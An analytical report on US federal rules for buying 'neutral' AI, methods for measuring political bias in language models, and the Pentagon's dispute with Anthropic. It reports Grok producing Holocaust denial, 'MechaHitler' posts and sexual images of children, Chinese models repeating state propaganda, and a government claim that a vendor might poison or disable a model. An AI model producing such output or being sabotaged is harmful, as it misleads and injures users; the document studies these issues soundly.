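The Pentagon produced such language on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, sent its buyers a memo with three attachments. The first is a form on which the office requesting the AI chooses how much disclosure to ask for. The second lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third contains wording for the contract. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the templates to the risk of a purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

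A company can therefore sell the same chatbot to two parts of the government on different terms. Under the GSA clause, it promises to make reasonable efforts to ensure accurate answers, while under a Pentagon contract it may also have to show that the model is ideologically neutral. Since OMB's memo exempts national security systems, the Pentagon's rules presumably matter most for ordinary office software.

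### Three hard cases

The truth-seeking principle works well when a user asks whether the United States needed to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima to end the war with Japan. Historians disagree about how close Japan was to surrendering and how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war mattered, so a good answer sets out the evidence and acknowledges the disagreement. The principle also guards against invented uncertainty, because it calls for uncertainty only where reliable information conflicts. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok expressed scepticism that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, a subject on which reliable information does not conflict.

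A harder question is why Black families in America have less housing wealth than white families. A truthful answer would mention that from the 1930s the federal agency that insured mortgages largely refused to insure them in Black neighbourhoods. Many scholars call this systemic racism, a concept on Trump's list. A model could probably comply by describing the policy and noting who uses the term. But a vendor afraid of losing a contract might train its model to avoid the subject, violating the truth-seeking principle to satisfy the neutrality one.

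Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. Trump called climate change a "con job" at the United Nations in September 2025, yet his order on federal AI purchasing supports the scientists' position. It requires models to prioritise scientific inquiry, and reporting a well-supported finding isn't manipulating an answer. Whether to tax carbon is a separate question, on which a neutral model should present more than one view. But the same White House told NIST to delete references to climate change, so a vendor could reasonably wonder how an official applying the order would judge an answer that says humans are warming the planet.

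A company might train its model to promote racial equity and say so above the box where users type. It can rely on the order's exception for judgements that users can easily see, but the ban on "dogmas such as DEI" still counts against it. GSA's March draft, which had no exception, would have ruled the model out. Under the October clause, the company could sell the model if its factual answers were accurate, though GSA could suspend it at any time.

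Real vendors face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, including on sensitive subjects. A contracting officer could treat these documents as evidence of transparency or as an admission of bias. If officials treat them as admissions, companies will publish less, which would defeat the purpose of the order's disclosure provisions.

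### The case for the rules

The government, like any customer, may specify what it wants to buy. It has a particular reason to want politically neutral software, because it also serves people who voted against the administration and pays for the software partly with their taxes. Federal law already restricts campaigning by civil servants at work. A chatbot that answers questions about veterans' benefits or taxes does part of a civil servant's job, and it can give the same slanted answer to a million people.

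The Gemini case also showed that the problem is real. Google's engineers made a choice about how to represent race, and the public found out only because the results were absurd. A subtler adjustment to answers about immigration or policing could have gone unnoticed for years. On this argument, careful buyers should have been asking for the system prompt anyway.

The rules are also fairly modest as written. Trump applied them only to federal purchases, told OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and to account for technical limitations, and gave vendors time to correct faults. Apart from the reference to DEI, the two principles do not favour the right, and a Democratic president could use them to reject a model built to please conservatives.

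This is a good defence of disclosure and accuracy but a weaker one of neutrality, because the order gives officials no method for telling a slanted answer from a correct one they dislike.

### Vague terms and tests by the vendor

EPIC and its partners object that terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" come with no explanation of how a developer should build or measure them. A vague standard gives power to whoever interprets it, and GSA reserved the right to use its own tests. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she wanted the government to evaluate models for bias, but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could use the phrase to reject whatever they decided to call ideological.

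Contracts often contain vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", which courts can usually interpret by looking at what other companies in the industry do. That helps less with neutrality, on which the industry has no settled practice. Secret tests are harder to game, which is a legitimate reason to use them. GSA's June draft had a sensible compromise, under which the government would reveal a test once it relied on the result to punish a contractor.

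Merve Hickok (2026) made the opposite complaint in Lawfare, arguing that the rules are too weak because OMB's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. Both criticisms have merit. If an agency asks for bias results, the vendor chooses the questions and the scoring, and OMB does not require anyone to repeat the test. A company whose model is slanted on abortion could test it on tax policy instead and report excellent results. An agency can also keep using a model under the old terms of an existing contract until it wants to extend that contract.

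These two criticisms are compatible, because a rule can be too weak to catch careless vendors and also vague enough for officials to use against unpopular ones.

### The First Amendment

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to AI companies that the order was "patently unconstitutional" and urged them to fight it. He argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to make companies adopt political viewpoints.

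This is not true of all federal purchasing. When an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the agency is speaking and can decide what to say. The constitutional problem begins when a condition applies to more than the product the government buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could control how American groups spent grants for fighting AIDS, but could not require them, as organisations, to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive the money.

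For AI, that distinction depends partly on engineering. A vendor that can satisfy an agency with a separate system prompt can leave its public product unchanged. But if the vendor can comply only by retraining the model that all its customers use, federal officials are influencing what private customers read. Trump's order raises this problem by referring to models "developed in accordance with" the principles. The Supreme Court has protected contractors from retaliation for their political speech since 1996, so a developer would have an even stronger case if an agency dropped its compliant government product because officials disliked the version it sells to everyone else.

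### The complaint about Grok

On 28 August 2025, more than thirty groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of the federal government. Most of them generally opposed Trump's policies, as Axios (2025) noted, but they were asking him to enforce one of those policies. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok*, cites responses in which Grok claimed there was a "white genocide" in South Africa, questioned the Holocaust's death toll, denied climate change and, in July, called itself "MechaHitler".

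xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, which had told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. As with Google's tuning of Gemini, a developer gave a model a general political instruction and got results that it said it had never wanted. If Gemini's images of German soldiers showed ideological bias, Grok's MechaHitler posts probably did too.

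Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came close to agreeing at a Senate hearing on 10 September. When Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, confronted him with Grok's antisemitic posts, he said her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and were the kind of behaviour the order was meant to prevent. Rosen had also raised a WIRED report that the White House had pressed GSA to approve Grok, according to her office's transcript. Markey showed Kratsios a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Kratsios replied that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate, but did not address neutrality.

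Fifteen days later GSA announced a deal offering Grok to every agency until March 2027 for 42 cents per agency. In October the groups sent a second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), which treats Kratsios's answers as an official admission that Grok violates the order. This overstates what he said, because he condemned particular responses from the public chatbot and made no finding about the product GSA was buying.

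An agency official told FedScoop that GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. GSA and OMB did not respond when FedScoop asked about the second letter. In February 2026 the groups sent a third, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), after Grok produced sexual images of children and of women who had not consented. They complained that OMB had still not told agencies to remove Grok, and asked whether anyone had checked it against the order.

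When House members questioned Kratsios about the images, he suggested that agencies should dismiss employees who used Grok inappropriately, MeriTalk reported. That puts the responsibility on the user rather than the vendor. In March the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary about reports that the Pentagon was letting xAI into classified systems despite concerns at the NSA and GSA. The reported concerns at GSA are hard to reconcile with Grok passing the agency's own tests, unless they involved a later version or a different use.

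To show selective enforcement, critics need evidence that the government treated another vendor more strictly, as well as evidence that it accepted a bad model. GSA had made similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic for a dollar each, so in 2025 it looked willing to accept every major vendor. It also announced the Grok deal before OMB issued its guidance, which asks agencies to update older contracts only where practicable. The record up to that point suggests lax enforcement more than favouritism, though critics can now compare Grok's treatment with that of Anthropic, which had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

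Outsiders would struggle to settle the question from official records, because neither the order nor OMB's memo requires agencies to publish employees' complaints about biased answers, the results of their tests, or their reasons for ending a contract under the principles. GSA could answer much of the complaint about Grok by releasing the test it says Grok passed.

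## How political bias in language models is measured

Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, points out that the Trump administration has offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. Academics, AI companies and federal testers have each devised their own methods. These methods fall into roughly five kinds, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

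### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a quiz written for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the tester asks the model to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quiz converts the answers into a position on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

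David Rozado gave eleven quizzes of this kind to 24 models for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most models scored left of centre. The World's Smallest Political Quiz scores support for economic and personal freedom out of 100. The models averaged 33 on economic questions and 71 on personal ones, and most fell in the region labelled "progressive". However, most of the same models scored as centrist on the Nolan Test. Both quizzes are based on a chart by the American libertarian David Nolan, so the different results probably come from how the questions are worded or scored.

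The models' answers are also unstable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most earlier studies using the Political Compass test had forced models to pick one of its four options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and different answers again when they could reply in their own words. Their answers also varied with how the researchers forced a choice and how they paraphrased the statements. Paraphrasing should make little difference if a quiz measures a settled outlook.

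Defenders of the quizzes reply that a model's overall lean is steadier than its individual answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass partly because Rozado found a similar lean across many quizzes. This is a fair point, since random errors would push some models to the right and others to the left. But it only shows how models behave when they are made to choose from set answers, which users rarely make them do. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) criticises the quizzes for the same reason. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single left-right score hides too much. In its audit, models with private weights were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with public weights.

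### Human ratings of slant

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models. They removed the models' names and showed the answers in pairs to ordinary Americans, who judged which way each answer leaned. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), which reprints the study's abstract, reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each.

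Americans who rated language models' answers to 30 questions saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the questions, raters thought nearly every model's answer leaned left. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers added a simple instruction to be neutral, raters saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

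Because the parties agree, this finding is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance, and it is the best evidence that American users encounter a left-wing slant. But it measures perceptions, and the researchers caution that people can see accurate information as slanted. For example, a voter who believes that fraud decided the 2020 election will see a correct answer about it as biased. Instructing models to be neutral also made their answers more ambivalent, so training a model to please these raters might teach it to be vague.

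### Matched prompts from opposite sides

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts, such as a request for help defending Democratic healthcare policy and the same request for Republican policy. The model answers each prompt separately, and a second model grades the two answers together on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, meaning that both answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. The other two are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

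Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, analysis and jokes. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46 percent of its answers.

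The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded its own answers as well as those of other models. Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they could still make the same mistakes. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly recognised far-left content 19 percent of the time and far-right content 2 percent of the time. That was a different task, but the result is a reason to be careful about using models to judge political content.

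Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains the largest disagreement between graders, which was over Llama 4. As a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader defines engagement.

Claude also had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic disclosed this and said such prompts can appreciably change the results, so part of GPT-5's lower score may come from this difference.

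Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 removes that advantage by also reporting results without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Most of the gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of something. Mythos 5.1 failed only about 23 of 1,350 pairs, so the test will soon have little room to distinguish good models.

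### Graded axes of biased behaviour

OpenAI instead looks for particular kinds of bad behaviour in a single answer. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. The neutral prompt on immigration is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt begins with the statement that the country is "being invaded".

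GPT-5 thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, grades each response on five axes:

- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The rubric is strict enough that even OpenAI's own reference answers don't score zero. The worst-case scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

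A chatbot that eagerly agrees with angry users on both sides could pass as even-handed in Anthropic's matched-prompt test, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down each time for amplifying the user's language.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, which lowers the percentage. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political responses could show bias under this estimate. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and 0.01 percent of that is about 250,000 a day.

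The announcement covers only OpenAI's models and gives sample prompts with simplified grading instructions. Anthropic released its full set of prompts and instructions, which makes its test much easier for outsiders to repeat.

### Tests for a government's narratives

Federal testers have focused on Chinese propaganda. By July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and checking how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025).

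CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its first results that September, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, the testers asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in both English and Chinese, and checked each answer for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones.

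DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. An American who used V3.1 in English would therefore have met this material about twice as often as with an American model, but in only 2 to 3 more answers per hundred.

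The language gap was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its question set. CAISI's next major reports did not cover this subject. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers capability and cost, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from the following summer, covers only hacking.

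In August 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven Chinese chatbots on a small sample of ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 percent of the time (Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026)). Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid important information and inserted Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonian security, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

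Researchers disagree about whether the slant survives when another company builds on a Chinese model, so a buyer would need to test the finished product. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove it. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model distilled from one of DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", whereas the original had said there was no evidence of such camps.

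This kind of test has a practical advantage because testers can use a government's published positions to decide what to look for. The same method would work for any government's talking points, including the US government's, but CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi cover only the Chinese government's.

### Three standards of neutrality

These tests rely on different standards of neutrality. Anthropic's standard is equal treatment, which means a model gives opposing sides equally good help. A second standard is closeness to average public opinion. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a version of it in 2023, when they compared models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys. A third is fidelity to evidence, which means a model reports what the best evidence supports, regardless of which side it favors. CAISI relies on this standard when it counts a Chinese narrative as inaccurate.

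These standards produce different results on the same question. In a Gallup poll in autumn 2023, 77 percent of Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. The FBI later estimated that violent and property crime had fallen that year. The death penalty is a moral question, and 53 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2024 that they favoured it for murder.

| Standard | Did US crime rise in 2023? | Should the state execute murderers? |
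|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Make equally good cases that it rose and that it fell | Make equally good cases for and against |
| Average public opinion | It rose | Yes, by a narrow majority |
| Fidelity to evidence | It fell | No verdict, though evidence bears on parts of the question, such as wrongful convictions |

Equal treatment works well for the death penalty but badly for crime, where the model would have to argue for a claim the figures contradict. Evidence can settle only the crime question. Public opinion gives the wrong answer on crime, and following it on the death penalty would leave out nearly half the country. The two federal principles combine evidence with something close to equal treatment. That is sensible if the tester can first separate factual questions from moral ones, but many political questions are both. Whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, depends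 on how many jobs would be lost and on how much those jobs matter compared with higher pay.

The public opinion standard also depends on which public the tester chooses. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), by researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on 107 Swedish political issues before Sweden's election. The models carried out 77 kinds of writing task and produced about 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral about the issue and compared the results with the parties' positions. Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

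The Washington Post got a different result in an American test earlier in 2026. Leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments, according to KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), and ChatGPT took positions associated with the left in 80 percent of its answers, according to the Israeli news site Walla (2026). The two tests used different questions and scoring, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both could be right about the same model, because universal public healthcare, for example, is a mainstream position in Sweden and a left-wing one in the United States.

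### How the choice of topics changes a score

Suppose a tester runs 100 matched pairs of prompts and the model treats 90 of the pairs evenly. Eight of the ten failures concern factual claims. In one, the first prompt asks for research showing that childhood vaccines cause autism, and the second asks for research showing that they don't. The model corrects the claim in the first prompt and answers the second in full.

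The model scores 90 percent, but a tester can change that score by adding or removing pairs, even if the model's behavior stays the same. If those eight are the only factual pairs, removing them raises the score to 90 out of 92, or about 98 percent. If the set also contained 12 factual pairs that the model treated evenly, removing all 20 would give 78 out of 80, which is also about 98 percent. Adding eight more pairs like the vaccine one would lower the score to 90 out of 108, or 83 percent, if the model failed those too.

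Removing factual pairs can also be unfair, because a model may get facts wrong in a way that favours one party. A better approach would be to score factual pairs against the evidence, score the rest for equal treatment, and publish both results.

Anthropic gave all its pairs equal weight, so an obscure topic counted as much as abortion or immigration. It acknowledged that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public.

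### Where measured slants come from

Researchers usually propose three causes: the text a model learns from, the human feedback used in post-training, and deliberate rules.

The evidence that training text causes political bias is strongest on China. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data and evidence that it can influence models' answers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when questioned in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, so the Chinese text their models learned from is the most likely explanation. DeepSeek's model shows a similar pattern. Dartmouth's *Student Research Examines Loyalties of Language Models* (2026) reports that it rated Xi Jinping highest in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and rated Western leaders more favourably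 in English.

Training text less clearly explains models' left-wing slant on American politics. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado found that base models, which have only been pre-trained, scored near the political centre on quizzes, while chat models scored left of centre. This suggests that the slant comes from post-training. But base models often answer incoherently, as Rozado notes, and random answers tend to average out near the centre. Base models may therefore already have a slant that the quizzes don't detect.

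Some direct evidence suggests that human feedback contributes to political bias. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on people's ratings moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues found that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, leaned left when trained on ordinary human preferences. Reward models that the researchers trained only to prefer true statements to false ones also leaned left, so the raters' politics can't be the whole explanation.

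Deliberate rules are the best-documented cause of political bias, at least in China. In 2023 the government directed AI companies to teach their models to stick to "core socialist values", according to The Washington Times (2025). CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises research that found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1, so the censorship remains when someone runs the model on their own computer. In the United States, the clearest examples are xAI's instructions to Grok and Google's tuning of Gemini's image generation. Rozado also tested two models built to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and both scored as intended, so a developer can produce a slant in either direction. No comparable evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic told its models to favour the left.

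The cause of a model's bias matters for federal buyers because the neutrality principle covers only judgements that developers "intentionally encode". A model that absorbed a slant from its training text could be as biased as one whose developer chose it, without breaking that part of the rule.

### Whether a model can be neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be fully neutral. They give three philosophical reasons. First, neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Second, there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is also a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Third, nobody can fully verify neutrality, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain. On the technical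 side, they add that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model that answers partly at random can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

They think developers should still try, because neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, four for a single answer, three for a whole system and one for the market.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
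|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users don't get information they may need |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | The choice of facts can still suggest a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still persuade people |
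| Uniform neutrality | Everybody gets the same answer, whatever their politics or location | The model can't tailor its help |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's slant | Users may be swayed even if they know about it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Users may not know the slants or compare the answers |

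One objection is that the argument also applies to judges and civil servants. They can't be perfectly neutral either, but people can usually tell a fair judge from one who favours a party. Fisher and colleagues largely accept this, so they recommend approximating neutrality. Their argument therefore counts against a contract that requires guaranteed neutrality, but not against one that requires reasonable efforts. They also acknowledge the philosophical reply that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which nobody justifies a rule by claiming that one way of life is superior.

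The approximations also conflict, which is a more serious problem. A model with uniform neutrality gives everyone the same answer, while one with reflective neutrality gives conservatives and liberals different answers. It seems a stretch to call the second "neutrality", and a benefits office could hardly use a chatbot that changed its account of a policy to suit the applicant's politics.

Political judgements enter the researchers' own test, which put several types of question to four models. GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour they wanted, offering several viewpoints on 99 percent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. But GPT-4o also classified all the answers, and two people who checked a sample reached 75 percent agreement. The researchers decided that models should answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly,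 without presenting other views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly because it offered several viewpoints on 69 percent of those questions. The declaration includes rights to medical care and to join a trade union, and many American conservatives would think it fair to present more than one view on what governments owe people in those areas.

### What a federal buyer can learn from the tests

OMB's memo allows agencies to ask vendors for their evaluations. Results like Anthropic's could show an agency whether a model refuses one political side's requests more often, whether a new version is more even-handed than the last, and how much the system prompt matters. Knowing the system prompt's effect is useful because many agencies will write their own.

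But the companies are measuring their own products, and they have a commercial reason to look neutral. Fortune noted that Anthropic publicised its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". To its credit, Anthropic reported that two rivals' models scored slightly higher than its own, and it released the materials for others to check.

The tests also leave out much of what an agency would use a chatbot for. Both companies concentrated on American politics. Anthropic scored one answer to one short prompt at a time, and OpenAI excluded answers that draw on web search. A veterans' benefits chatbot that holds long conversations in Spanish and answers from agency documents could behave quite differently. Neither test can show whether a developer intended a slant, and the federal rule depends partly on intent.

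An agency could fill some of these gaps by running Anthropic's prompts on the exact product it plans to buy, with its own system prompt and topics. It should also write new prompt pairs and keep them private, since a developer can train a model on published ones. People from both parties could grade a sample of the answers, and factual questions could be scored separately. If the product builds on a Chinese model, the agency should also test it in Chinese for Beijing's narratives, because English questions alone would have missed most of what CAISI found in Kimi.

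The agency would also need enough pairs. With 100 pairs, a score of 90 percent has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the agency couldn't reliably distinguish a model that scores 94 percent from one that scores 97. With Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the margin of error at those scores is about one point.

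## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: safety limits described as ideology

On 27 February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" over two clauses in its terms of use. They barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. No test of a model's political slant would detect these clauses. Days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". One federal court has since ruled that he broke the law, while another has ruled that he acted lawfully under a different statute.

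### From contract terms to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but the two prohibitions always applied to them.

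In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use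 and the second that the department needs it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed formal findings against the company under two procurement statutes. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

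### Two descriptions of the same terms

Anthropic presented the limits mainly as a judgement about what Claude could do safely. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also warned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

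Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the law already determines what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that forbids a lawful operation puts its own judgement above that of elected officials. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, makes the practical argument that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

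The Pentagon's best evidence of a veto is Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing a swarm of incoming drones would hardly have time for that call. But Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its terms. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the department had installed.

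OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, helps show what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected two principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, which sound much like Anthropic's limits. But OpenAI agreed to allow all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law and policy to define the limits. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards in an internal memo as "safety theater". If Altman described the agreement correctly, the Pentagon could accept the principles but not limits set by a supplier, which would still bind the military if the law, or the government's reading of it, changed.

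### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and Hegseth's finding under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law. On 26 March Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* quotes her conclusion that the government had "no legitimate basis" to infer that Anthropic might become a saboteur. Law&Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive* reports that a government lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had "no legal effect", and could not explain why Hegseth had announced it. Michael called the injunction "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual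 errors.

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. On free speech, she found that the company's public criticism of the Pentagon was a substantial reason for its punishment. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memo justifying the supply chain finding, Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the restrictions had existed for two years without anyone documenting a security concern.

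She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it a chance to respond first. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, a mistake Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government later stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version of the model.

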